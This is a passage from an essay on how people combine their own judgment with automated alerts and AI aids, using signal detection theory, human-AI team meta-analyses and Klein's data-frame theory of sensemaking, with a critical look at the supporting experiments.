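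*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of wearable patient monitors, covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases disabled them. Ignoring an alarm that is almost always false is not irrational in itself, but a nurse who stops checking loses the chance to tell the rare real alarm from the false ones.

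The effect varies across studies. In the driving study *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings in both the more and the less reliable conditions. Earlier simulator studies had produced conflicting results on whether the false-alarm rate affects compliance.

### The best that a pair can do

An alert that only sounds or stays silent discards information, because evidence just above the criterion and overwhelming evidence produce the same sound. Suppose instead that the machine reports how strong its evidence is, and that the operator can put their own impression on the same scale. If the errors of the two are independent, the best rule is to weight each judgment by the sensitivity of its source and add them up. The sensitivity of the pair is then

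d′(pair) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(machine)²)

The squares come from the weighting, which makes the difference between the average total for a fault and the average total for no fault equal to the sum of the two squared sensitivities. The variance of the total equals the same sum, so dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the square root of that sum.

An operator with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2.0 can together reach 2.5, since 1.5² + 2.0² = 2.5². If faults and non-faults are equally common and neither partner has a bias, the operator alone is right 77% of the time, the machine 84%, and the ideal pair 89%. The weights hardly matter here, since a plain average of the two judgments gives a d′ of 2.47. The gain over the machine alone shrinks as the machine's lead over the operator grows. With a machine at 4.0, the same operator could raise the pair's d′ only to 4.27.

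Correlated errors reduce the gain. If glare on a camera lens misleads the software, it may well mislead the person looking at the picture, whose agreement then adds little. With a correlation r between the two errors, the best squared sensitivity becomes

d′(pair)² = (d′(operator)² + d′(machine)² − 2r·d′(operator)·d′(machine)) / (1 − r²)

For the same pair, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the ideal combined sensitivity from 2.5 to about 2.1. A correlation of 0.75 lowers it to exactly 2.0, which is the machine's sensitivity alone, so the operator contributes nothing.

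Operators' judgments can also become correlated with the machine's if they read its verdict before examining the evidence. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives limits on what such teams can achieve, which include a term for correlated errors. It connects this term to Lorenz and colleagues' finding that when people see one another's estimates, the estimates become less diverse and the group can become less accurate. One remedy is to collect the two judgments separately and combine them with a formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this produces more accurate decisions than showing people the AI's answer as advice.

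Limiting an alert to yes or no reduces an operator's best possible sensitivity less than one might expect. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment, gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar that subtracts 0.3 times the product of the operator's and machine's sensitivities from the sum of their squares, then takes the square root. For sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0, the result is about 2.3, so an operator who used a yes-or-no alert perfectly would still do better than either the operator or the machine alone.

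### How people combine their judgment with a machine's

Operators usually fall well short of these figures. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall with 108 people at an Australian university, who judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in pictures where the split was only 52 to 48. Before some of the pictures, an automated aid gave its verdict. The participants knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they found out after every picture whether their answer had been correct.

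Without the aid, the participants were right on about 84% of the pictures. With it they were right on about 90%, which was still less often than the aid itself, so they would have done better to copy it every time. Their sensitivity was 1.0 below the ideal for graded judgments and 0.69 below the best possible use of yes-or-no judgments.

In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, such as "Orange 2.14." Participants did no better with the number than without it, and seem to have ignored it. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants were saving effort. Even a crude rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and their own judgment when it was low, would have helped.

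The participants leaned toward the aid's answer, but they moved their own criterion only about half as far as they should have. They did roughly as well as someone who followed the aid on a random 93% of the pictures and judged the rest themselves, but their pattern of answers did not fit that strategy or any of the other six that Bartlett and McCarley compared. Two looser models fitted equally well. In one, people shift their criterion too little, so they overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. In the other, each person defers to the aid at some fixed rate, whatever they see. The researchers preferred the first because the second required people's rates to be spread almost evenly from never to always.

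People fall further short of making ideal use of an aid as the aid becomes more reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Performance was close to ideal with the 60% aid, since ignoring it is nearly the right policy, and fell further from ideal as reliability rose. *Leaving money on the table* (2026), with 127 participants, found the largest shortfall when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when people most need help.

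These studies used simple pictures and mostly student participants, but professionals do not always benefit from an aid either. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners had an average d′ of 2.31 and novices 1.32. A diagnostic aid improved the novices' detection but not the screeners'. Under the ideal rule, any aid whose errors were independent of the operator's should have helped both groups, though the screeners less. Either the aid mostly flagged what the screeners could already see, or the screeners did not use it.

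People can also rely on a machine too much, as in automation complacency, when they stop checking it. To distinguish this from relying on it too little, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. A person whose first answer was wrong may adopt the AI's correct one or keep their own, and a person whose first answer was right may keep it or abandon it. When the two agree from the start, the experimenter cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI at all.

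### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

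People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two partners, the person or the AI, working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is strict because it picks the better partner in hindsight, and in a small experiment the higher of two scores is partly luck. It is also lenient, because an ideal pair with independent errors should beat the better partner, not just match it.

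When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment in the collection showed both patterns. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine, though they did not test this directly.

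The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose among set options, as an operator does with most alerts. They gained 0.19 when people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but that gain was based on 34 effects and could be due to chance.

Most of those AI systems predate the spread of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effects included a measurement of the AI alone, and there the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The two sets of studies barely overlap, so their agreement is some additional evidence. However, the checks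 on the agents' work were small, and the experiments that measured the AI alone may differ from the rest. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea that the two should bring different information, but other features of those experiments could also explain the result.

Face matching has produced a similar result. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated face recognition system. Most became more accurate, and those with a higher opinion of the system improved more, but the average participant did not outperform the system. When the machine is more accurate than the person, the easiest way to raise their joint score is for the person to defer more often, which can happen without any gain in understanding.

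### When the alert changes the question

A supporter of data-frame theory can accept all these results and still object to the calculation. Bayes's rule redistributes probability among hypotheses already listed, and the worked example listed only two, that the pump is faulty and that it is sound. The actual problem may be a loose sensor, or a blocked valve further down the line that makes a sound pump behave oddly. If the operator has not thought of the valve, no amount of evidence will raise the probability that it is blocked.

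The objection also applies to the evidence. The odds of 4 to 1 came from the operator's own inspection, which was treated as independent of the alert. But an alert about a bearing fault sends the operator to listen to the bearing, so "nothing unusual" means only that the bearing seemed normal. Without the alert, they might have looked at the pressure gauge or noticed a puddle under the seal. The principal at Kenwood enlarged the picture after reading that it might contain a gun, and a person looking for a gun sees a hand around a dark object differently from a person who isn't.

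A Bayesian can fix part of this problem. Bayes' rule does not require independent evidence, because the operator can ask how likely the inspection's result would be given both the fault and the alert. The operator can also add hypotheses. But someone has to supply the new hypotheses and likelihoods, because the rule does not. Much of data-frame theory tries to explain how people work these out.

Researchers use the ideal rule as a yardstick, not as a description of how people think. It lets them distinguish an aid that carries little information from an operator who leaves good information unused. As Bartlett and McCarley note, participants could have followed the rule only by knowing how their own impressions varied, how the aid's evidence varied and how the two compared in sensitivity, and then computing a weighted average for every picture. In the dot experiments, the aid was good and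 participants left much of its information unused, however they reached their decisions.

The reply holds for dots, baggage and pumps, where an experimenter or engineer knows the possible states and can check afterward which one was true. But it mostly leaves out understanding. A participant who copied the aid's answer on every picture would have outscored the people who tried to weigh it, without knowing the basis for any of its answers. The standard is also of little use while the operator is still working out what the possibilities are. A likelihood ratio for the stall warning could have helped the pilots of Flight 447 only once they were considering a stall.

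## Data-frame theory: fitting data to frames and frames to data

Data-frame theory is about how people arrive at the hypotheses and evidence that Bayes's rule takes as given. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006), Klein, Moon and Hoffman start from the observation that people trying to understand an event always begin with some viewpoint, however minimal, and change it as they acquire data. The fullest statement of the theory is a 2007 chapter by Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso, *A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking*, which draws on studies of people such as nurses, soldiers and naval officers. The chapter defines sensemaking as "the deliberate effort to understand events" (quoted in Matuschak's reading notes, *Klein et al*). People usually make that effort after a surprise; otherwise they recognize what is going on and continue their work.

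### What a frame does

A frame accounts for data and guides the search for more. Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, give the example of the script for eating in a restaurant, where a hostess seats the guests and a server takes orders for drinks, then appetizers, then the meal. A guest who knows the script takes a person approaching with a notepad for the server, ignores the color of the server's shoes, and would be surprised to get the bill before the food. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, write more generally that a frame defines the elements of a situation, their significance and their relations to one another, separates relevant signals from noise, and supplies expectations about what will happen next.

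In this theory, people construct their data as well as their explanations. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* reprints an example from the 2007 chapter. During a Marine Corps exercise, a young sergeant overlooking the desert saw an enemy tank move along a trail and take cover, and reported it. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank. He knew that tanks tend not to operate alone, so he searched the places from which another tank could have kept watch over this one, and found one. Reasoning in the same way, he found the rest of a camouflaged tank company, which was blocking a choke point, and then a hidden logistics command post.

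"Constructing" data here means sampling a scene that contains far more than anyone can take in and deciding what each sample is an instance of, rather than inventing them. The general saw part of a company where the sergeant saw a tank taking cover. Because of this frame, the general also had reason to look again at certain patches of desert that seemed empty, which the sergeant had no reason to search.

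In this story, "frame" refers to two kinds of belief. The general's knowledge that tanks move in groups is generic and applies in any desert, while his belief that a company was blocking this choke point is specific to one place and day. Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, object that the theory conflates the two. An operator can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, an air traffic controller may understand how conflict alerts work and still be wrong about the two aircraft on the screen.

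### Anchors

Sieck and colleagues hold that one or two key pieces of data, which they call anchors, are enough to bring a first frame to mind, and that people use three or four anchors at most.

Another case from the 2007 chapter illustrates the role of anchors. Captain B., an Army staff officer, was trying to understand why two helicopters had collided on a training exercise, killing everyone in one of them. At first he knew only that it had happened at night, and he supposed that a crew wearing night-vision goggles had let their helicopter drift into the other. When he learned that the weather had been bad, he thought they might have flown into cloud. Then he found out that they had been flying below the clouds and that the rear helicopter had been carrying a load on a sling. He now thought the weight had kept it from slowing down in time.

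This explanation raised the question of why the helicopter with the sling load was at the back, since it is less agile than the others and should fly in front. Someone who blames the clouds has no reason to ask this. The wind had shifted, so the crews had replaced a straight approach with a U-turn they had not rehearsed, and had moved the loaded helicopter to the rear so that it could still drop its load in the right place. The leader came in fast and turned, the next two broke away because they could not make the turn safely at that speed, and the loaded helicopter flew into the leader.

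The chapter counts four anchors in the final story: the sling load, the change of wind, the riskier formation and the difficulty of the turn. It treats the lack of time to practice and the command's approval of a risky mission as other contributing information. The limit of three or four anchors therefore depends partly on which facts a researcher decides to call anchors, and a case like this could hardly refute it.

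Captain B. stopped when he had no important facts left to explain. According to Matuschak, sensemaking ends when the frame explains all the key data and no key part of the frame is unclear. A false frame can meet both conditions if the person has not yet seen the facts that contradict it, so the order in which facts arrive matters. Commoncog, summarizing the chapter, adds that people recover less easily from a bad anchor the earlier they adopt it, and that they find it hard to reuse a fact that anchored one frame as the anchor of another.

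### Fragmentary mental models

The general and Captain B. worked with pieces of knowledge, for instance that tanks tend not to operate alone and that a sling load makes a helicopter slower to stop. Klein's group calls such a local piece of causal knowledge or rule of thumb a fragmentary mental model. Phillips and Battaglia report that in most of the incidents they examined, people had no comprehensive model of the situation and instead combined causal connections, rules of thumb and principles, sometimes borrowing a principle from another field.

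Sieck and colleagues go further and call a comprehensive mental model of a complex, open system (one that outside events keep affecting, such as a battlefield or a hospital ward) "unrealistic," even for most experts. In their view, people assemble a model "just in time" from the fragments that the case seems to call for, rather than retrieving a finished one from memory. Experts do better than novices mainly because they have more fragments, with more accurate content and finer distinctions, and can build richer frames from them.

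The evidence for this comes largely from interviews and from sessions in which people commented on a scenario as it unfolded. People mention the knowledge they used and have less reason to mention what else they knew. These methods therefore provide better evidence that people can manage without a complete model than that nobody has one.

If Sieck and colleagues are right, people who supervise complicated automation understand it in fragments, such as "the camera software does badly in glare" or "the alert ignores clearances." Whether they can make sense of a particular conclusion depends on whether they have the relevant fragment. An adequate model of a machine would then be one that includes the fragments its operator needs.

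### Six things people do with a frame

Once people have a first frame, they may elaborate it, question it, preserve it, compare it with another, seek a new one, or reframe. These activities have no fixed order, and people often only elaborate the frame.

People elaborate a frame by filling in its gaps and extending it, as the general did tank by tank. They can also do this by acting on the situation. A naval commander who could not tell whether an unidentified aircraft was hostile locked his weapon sights on it, and the pilot turned around. The commander concluded that the aircraft was hostile but not a threat for the moment. Phillips and Battaglia call provoking a response like this "shaking the tree." Elaboration goes wrong when the frame is wrong, because people keep collecting the kind of facts it leads them to look for. The 2007 chapter cites a study by Patterson and colleagues in which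 intelligence analysts whose first articles were misleading often carried the distortion into the rest of their searches.

People question a frame when something violates an expectation that came with it. The chapter quotes a neonatal intensive care nurse who was looking after a premature baby, normally alert and progressing well. When the baby's mother came to hold her, the baby lay limp and hardly responded. The monitors and the blood pressure were normal, so a nurse who did not know this baby would have had little reason for concern. At this stage people know only that something does not fit. The frame may be wrong, the situation may have changed, or the data may be inaccurate. People with vague expectations miss this step because very little would surprise them.

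People who notice a misfit may decide that the frame is still right and preserve it. They are often correct, since sensors fail and witnesses make mistakes. At about 4:00, the nurse found undigested food in the baby's stomach and thought it might not have settled because the mother had been holding the baby. That was a reasonable guess, but it also had the form of a knowledge shield, an argument that protects a frame by explaining away a fact that doesn't fit. At the time, people have no sure way to tell a knowledge shield from a good explanation. Continuing to protect a frame that should have been dropped is called fixation. Sieck and colleagues note that one error then tends to lead to another, as when lost travelers misidentify one landmark after the next.

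When people compare frames, they try to fit the same facts into two frames. Phillips and Battaglia describe neonatal nurses who gather evidence that a baby is healthy while building a second account in which the baby is developing an infection. By 5:00 this baby was gray, with blue rings around her eyes, and was having more episodes of interrupted breathing and slow heartbeat. Laboratory tests then confirmed an infection. Commoncog credits the nurse with a ready-made "sepsis" frame, but in the quoted account the nurse mentions infection only when the results arrive. Before that, she says the staff knew the baby was "in trouble," so the second frame may have been vaguer than the theory suggests.

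People most often fail to compare frames because they have no second frame, and novices have fewer fragments from which to build one. Some doctors solve this by keeping in mind a group of diseases that produce the same symptoms and ruling them out one at a time. The method suits medicine because such a group stays valid for years. Commoncog reports that even experts can handle only two or three frames at once and perform worse when they try to hold more.

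The need for a second frame also underlies the theory's unorthodox view of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. According to the 2007 chapter, people may need a rival frame before they can search for evidence against their own, because otherwise they do not know what such evidence would look like. What resembles a bias "may simply be the use of a frame to guide information seeking." This plausibly explains why warnings to keep an open mind do so little good. But using a frame to guide a search can still mislead people, as it misled Patterson's analysts.

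People who have rejected their frame and have no other must look for new anchors to find one. Captain B. did this each time a new fact spoiled his explanation. The search depends on the fragments people already have, which let them see that a fact is significant. People without these fragments may find nothing that fits, or settle for a poor frame because it is the only one they can think of.

In reframing, people adopt a new frame and go back over what they know. They choose new anchors, recover facts they had dismissed, reinterpret others, and may change their goals. Once the nurse accepted that the baby was ill, the baby's limpness at 2:30 and the food in her stomach at 4:00 could both count as symptoms. People who accept a new frame but skip this review keep old explanations that no longer make sense.

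### A student pilot over Ohio

Phillips and Battaglia follow one person through most of these activities. Joe, who was training for a private pilot's license, set out alone in a Cessna 172 for an airport about 45 minutes to the south, in nearly perfect weather. His planned route passed over several small towns and airports, and his map showed the size of the towns and the direction of the runways. The route and its waypoints were his frame. He relied on his instruments to stay on the route, including a directional gyroscope, which shows the aircraft's heading. The gyroscope drifts, so pilots set it to match the magnetic compass.

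As Joe passed the towns, he matched them to the plan, which Phillips and Battaglia class as elaborating the frame. The first town looked larger than it should have, and Joe assumed it had grown since the map was made. That assumption was a knowledge shield. The runway at the first airport was off by 20 or 30 degrees, and this did not bother him, although he had no explanation for it. He seems to have been preserving his frame as well as elaborating it.

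About half an hour into the flight, another town looked wrong, and the next runway was more than 45 degrees off. Joe now questioned his frame and thought he might be lost. He checked his instruments, which showed him on course and seemed to be working, and he continued to fly by them. Phillips and Battaglia give this as an example of preserving a frame. His check was unlikely to expose the error because he tested his frame against the same instruments it was based on. Comparing the gyroscope with the magnetic compass might have revealed the fault, but the account doesn't mention him doing so.

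Each of the misfits was weak evidence, and Joe had some excuse for discounting it. Suppose that he began with a 1% chance of being off course, and that each misfit was three times as likely if he was off course as if he was on it. One misfit raises the chance only to about 3%, but four of them, if they are independent evidence, raise it to about 45%. A pilot who explains each one away and then forgets it never adds them up. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

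Joe then noticed that trees covered the land below, although his map showed flat ground along the whole route. He believed that farmers had cleared all the flat land in Ohio, so he reasoned that this land could not be flat. The map showed higher ground to the east, so he might have drifted that way. Phillips and Battaglia use the belief about farmland as an example of a fragmentary mental model. Joe knew little else about the landscape, but this fragment and the map were enough to lead him toward the right explanation. He was still unsure, because the instruments showed him on course.

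Phillips and Battaglia write that Joe did not compare frames. He did have a second frame, which was correct, but he apparently did not test the earlier misfits against it by looking on the map for towns and runways farther east that resembled the ones he had passed.

At the Ohio River, Joe could no longer explain the differences away. The bends of a large river and the factory smokestacks on its banks are much harder to mistake than a town, which can outgrow its map. He knew that he was lost and began to look for a frame that would explain his position. By comparing the river with his map, he found that he was 30 to 40 miles east of where he intended to be. He then reframed, using the river as his new anchor, and planned another route to his destination. After he landed, mechanics found that the directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees. An error of that size would put an aircraft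 about 34 miles to one side after 100 miles of flight, which is consistent with the account.

The anchor that misled Joe was an instrument reading, from which he concluded that he was on course. A navigation computer that took its heading from the same gyroscope and displayed "on course" would have given him that conclusion directly.

### A machine's conclusion as datum, anchor or frame

Klein's group has published little about what happens when a machine has already interpreted the data. One can infer from the theory that operators may treat an automated conclusion as one more datum, as an anchor, or as a ready-made frame, but Sieck and colleagues directly support only the first of these.

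Discussing software for intelligence analysts, Sieck and colleagues warn that tools cannot "directly transmit understanding (frames)" to their users. Analysts always interpret a tool's output through their own frames, even when the software has processed it heavily. The controller who knows that conflict alerts ignore clearances interprets two flashing labels in this way. When operators treat an automated conclusion as a datum, they can do anything with it that people do with data, including explain it away. The Airbus crews who dismissed brief stall warnings as spurious seem already to have had a frame in which such warnings meant nothing.

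An automated conclusion may also arrive before the operator has any frame and then serve as an anchor. The alert at Kenwood High School probably worked this way. If it led the principal to adopt the frame of an armed student, that frame guided how they inspected the picture and gave them no reason to look for a cancellation. The inspector general's findings cover the principal's actions more than their thinking, so this is a guess.

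Whether a conclusion can itself be a frame is less clear. Sieck and colleagues seem to rule it out, since they place frames in the mind of the person making sense of events, but Attfield and colleagues place some frames outside the mind. They studied a military exercise in which analysts identified enemy units from intercepted radio messages. The analysts had a printed table listing each type of radio, its frequency range and the level of command that used it, and they crossed out every radio that could not have sent a given message. Attfield and colleagues regard such tables as generic frames in physical form.

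A label on a radar screen can be a frame, just as a printed table can. The label "anti-radiation missile" identifies a track for a Patriot crew, implies that it is heading for their radar and will keep coming, and suggests a response. The crew can accept all of this without knowing anything else about such missiles. But to question the label, they need expectations that the track could violate, and these come from their own fragments of knowledge. An operator who knows how fast an anti-radiation missile flies can compare that with the track's speed. Without such a fragment, the operator can only decide whether to trust the system.

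## Experiments behind the data-frame theory

Much of the evidence Klein's group gathered for the theory comes from a project their company, Klein Associates, ran for the US Army from June 2001 to June 2004. Sieck and colleagues describe the project year by year, so it is clear which results came before the theory and which came after. The researchers built the theory from the early results, so those results can't also test it. A smaller study of Marine officers ran at the same time, and other researchers have since done relevant studies of controllers, anesthesiologists and crime scene examiners.

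### Situation reports from Bosnia

In the first year, six experienced and six inexperienced specialists in information operations, the Army's work of influencing what local people and opponents believe, read a series of situation reports one at a time and commented on what was going on. The researchers had written the reports, 11 to 17 for each scenario, from real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. In one scenario, refugees were moving into camps for the winter. Messages about supply routes and a tour by officials were mixed with signs of a sewage problem in one camp, which led to a cholera outbreak. Refugees leaving that camp then carried the disease to another.

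Klein's group expected the experts to reason in more complex ways than the novices, but Phillips and Battaglia write that the results surprised them. The researchers had sorted the participants' causal inferences into about 14 types, such as working back from an effect to its cause, and experts and novices used the same types. Both also looked for connections between messages, even those the researchers had added as noise.

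Experts found more connections than novices and made more use of them. They doubted the quality of some reports that novices accepted, and they kept asking what the Army could do about the situation, while novices tried to work out what was happening. Novices were also more likely to dismiss an important message as noise.

The novices were new only to information operations. In the 11 cases that the researchers later reanalyzed, the novices had served in the Army for an average of 18 years, against 20.3 for the experts, and differed mainly in their time in the specialty (1.13 years against 4.17). People with 18 years of practice at reading military reports may well reason about them as experts do, so the finding is weak evidence about beginners. With six people in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

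The first version of the theory, which had four parts, came out of this study and 14 accounts of getting lost while driving, which Klein Associates' own researchers supplied. In the second year the team interviewed seven experienced officers and went back through cases from earlier projects on fire commanders, neonatal nurses, naval officers, infantry leaders and Army captains. Each member noted where a case fitted the theory, contradicted it or fell outside it, and the group revised the theory until it had the six activities. Sieck and colleagues conclude that the six appear "necessary and sufficient" to cover the sensemaking they had seen. That was almost bound to be true, because they had kept adjusting the list to fit those cases. Testing the claim would require new cases, and coders who could reliably tell one activity from another.

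### Eleven officers and 232 statements

At the start of the third year, two coders who did not know the hypotheses took 11 of the officers' summaries of the Bosnia scenarios, five of them from experts, and split them into single statements. They labeled each statement by type, such as an inference, a request for information or a proposal for action.

Statements about making sense of the situation made up 68% of the experts' talk and 78% of the novices', while statements about decisions made up 22% and 11% (p = .063). Experts also used fewer hedging words such as "maybe", at .164 per statement against .273 for novices (p = .085). They seemed to separate the two kinds of thinking more, working out the situation first and then turning to action. On average, experts' statements about decisions came 13.18 places later in the transcript than their statements about the situation, compared with 3.75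 places for novices (p = .101).

None of these results reaches the usual threshold of .05, though the project's executive summary presents the separation of understanding from deciding as a finding, without a p value. The p values also understate the uncertainty, because the tests on hedging and on shares of talk counted statements instead of people. The hedging test treated 232 statements as independent observations, but one person's statements resemble one another, so a single novice with a habit of saying "maybe" counts about 20 times. If the correlation between statements by the same person were only 0.05, the effective number of statements would be about half as large, and the p value for the shares of talk would rise from .063 to about .25.

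The result on order avoids this problem because the researchers calculated one gap for each person. But they measured the gap as a number of places, so people who talk longer can have larger gaps, and the experienced officers generally had more to say. A 1993 study by Jan Maarten Schraagen, cited by Sieck and colleagues, gives some outside support for the result. When people in that study designed experiments, experts separated understanding the problem from working on a design, while novices tended to switch back and forth.

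The coders agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was .70 for the type of statement but only .52 for which of a scenario's three story lines a statement concerned. The lower agreement weakens the finding that experts did not follow more story lines than novices did.

The reanalysis could not test the six activities because the data were too coarse, so Sieck and colleagues merged the labels into three groups, elaborating, questioning and comparing. Elaborating accounted for .64 of the experts' sensemaking statements and .61 of the novices', questioning for .32 and .37, and comparing for .05 and .02. Experts and novices did not differ reliably (p = .584). The "questioning" category also differs from what the theory means by questioning. The coders had a label for noticing that something did not fit, but they never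 used it. They were working from summaries that the officers gave after several reports, by which time any surprise may have passed. The category consisted mostly of requests for information and admissions of not knowing, and an officer who asks how many refugees a camp holds is not necessarily doubting a frame.

### The governor and the bus

The group then ran two new studies with the same 60 people. Twenty were members of the public from around Dayton, Ohio, 23 had nearly finished training in information operations, and 17 had field experience. Each participant read a one-page description of a real incident that officers had at first misunderstood, then thought aloud about it.

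The first incident concerned the governor of an Afghan province, who supported the new government but had met with enemies of the United States more than once. The officer who reported the case first thought the governor naive and later half suspected him of being anti-American. After about two months and a meeting with the governor, the officer became convinced that the governor was trying to improve relations among the local factions. Only three of the 60 participants considered a similar explanation.

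The second incident took place in Kosovo, where US forces escorted a bus that carried Serb students out of their enclave to college. Two armored vehicles went with the bus at first, then one, and finally only a guard on board. Daily ridership fell from between 60 and 80 to 10. The students' mothers had stopped them from going, but the planners had assumed that college students make that decision themselves. The Army took a long time to find out about the mothers, even with the help of a Serb-born cultural adviser.

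| Share of participants who | Public (20) | Trainees (23) | Field experience (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| questioned the evidence against the governor | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| said that judgment of the governor should wait | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| took Afghan culture into account | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| considered that the governor might be pro-American | 50% | 17% | 47% |
| asked why the students had stopped riding | 10% | 4% | 29% |
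| asked whether someone else was deciding for them | 5% | 9% | 29% |

The result on culture is the strongest in the governor scenario (p = .003). Most of the others have p-values close to .05, and among more than a dozen comparisons, one or two would come that close by chance. The two coders also agreed only 56% of the time on whether a participant had suspended judgment. It is curious that the trainees were reluctant to think of the governor as a friend, since untrained members of the public thought of him that way as often as the field officers did. Perhaps the training had given the trainees only one frame for such a person so far. This explanation fits the theory, but Sieck and colleagues did not predict the pattern.

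They did have a prediction for the bus scenario, which they took from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar. In an experiment Dunbar published in 1993, people started from a wrong hypothesis and ran simulated tests to discover how genes control other genes. Those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain the results that did not fit tended to find it. Sieck and colleagues wanted to know whether experienced officers would also try to explain the information that did not fit.

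About 73% of the participants saw that the fall in ridership was the central problem, and experience made no difference. But the officers with field experience were about four times as likely to ask each of the two questions that led toward the answer. Five of the 17 field officers asked each question, compared with three of the 43 other participants. Sieck and colleagues report p = .02. An exact test is more suitable for counts this small and gives about .035, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

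Only three participants guessed that the family was deciding, and field experience did not make a correct guess more likely. Sieck and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the experienced officers asked better questions without already knowing the answer. It does not show that good questions fail to help, because nobody could answer the participants' questions, and with only three correct guesses the study had almost no chance of detecting a link between experience and accuracy.

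In both scenarios, a person with a single page can say what they would look for but never finds anything that could change their frame, which limits the scenarios as tests of the theory. Dunbar's participants could run their own tests, so that experiment comes closer to the process the theory describes, although it predates the theory.

### Ten lieutenants and an ambush

The Marine study did let participants act. Ten second lieutenants each played a platoon leader in a series of ambush scenarios on an electronic map, receiving radio messages and giving orders. An expert tactician played the other roles and occasionally interrupted to ask how the lieutenant was reading the situation and why. Each of the five training scenarios contained a different pitfall, such as springing the ambush too early, giving away the platoon's position, or meeting a larger force than expected.

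In a pilot, lieutenants who had been through one trap were no better at anticipating the next, although the terrain, the units and the mission were the same. Phillips and Battaglia concluded that the training had not produced a general sensemaking skill. They then wrote new scenarios that put some of the same traps on different terrain. The lieutenants did significantly better on a test scenario if they had trained on the corresponding trap (t = 2.69 and t = 2.85, both p < .025).

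This is the best evidence from Klein's group that understanding depends on specific pieces of knowledge, because the researchers controlled what people learned and then measured the effect. It is still thin, since the study had only ten participants, and the conference paper does not give the size of the improvement. The positive result is also stronger than the negative one, because a few mentored sessions may be enough to learn what a flanking move looks like but far too few to learn a general habit of doubting one's first impression. Nor does the result favor data-frame theory over Endsley's account, in which experience stores patterns that people later recognize. Under that account, we would also expect practice on a trap to help with the same trap elsewhere.

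If the finding holds for people who supervise machines, practice with alerts caused by glare would do little to prepare a school's safety staff for alerts caused by the position of a student's hand. Neither project tested this.

### Anesthesia and air traffic control

Research on anesthesia casts doubt on the idea that good sensemakers differ from poor ones only in their specific knowledge. In *Into the big muddy and out again*, a dissertation on operating-room crises, Rudolph traced doctors' failures to limits in reflection, communication and the ability to notice and correct their own errors, rather than to weak technical knowledge. Both findings may hold for the people studied. A new lieutenant may not know what a trap looks like, whereas a doctor in specialist training probably knows the possible causes of a breathing problem but can still fail to consider them in time.

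Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, describe four patterns in how doctors handled crises: stalling, fixating, vagabonding and adapting. Vagabonding means jumping from one diagnosis to the next without treating or testing any of them thoroughly. Klein's group wrote at length about people who hold on to a frame for too long, but much less about people who drop one too soon. A doctor who drops frames too soon may go through questioning, seeking and reframing without learning anything about the patient.

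Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model in which acting, interpreting cues and thinking of new diagnoses affect one another, and it reproduces all four patterns. Since they built it from the same cases, the match shows that their explanation is consistent, but not yet that it would predict how another group of doctors behaves. A later account, *From the Archives*, reports that the doctors were 39 anesthesia residents, all given the same simulated patient, and that confirmation bias, which researchers usually regard as a fault, can be helpful. Klein's group had reached a similar view from their interviews. The anesthesia researchers had their own theory, so the agreement gives this view some support, though neither project set out to test the other's claim.

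In a much larger study, *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023) put 102 anesthesiologists through four simulated emergencies and interviewed them after each one. They first analyzed 64 interviews, mainly to check that the interviews worked, and found that individuals interpreted and managed the same case differently. Different frames could explain this, but so could differences in knowledge, attention or caution.

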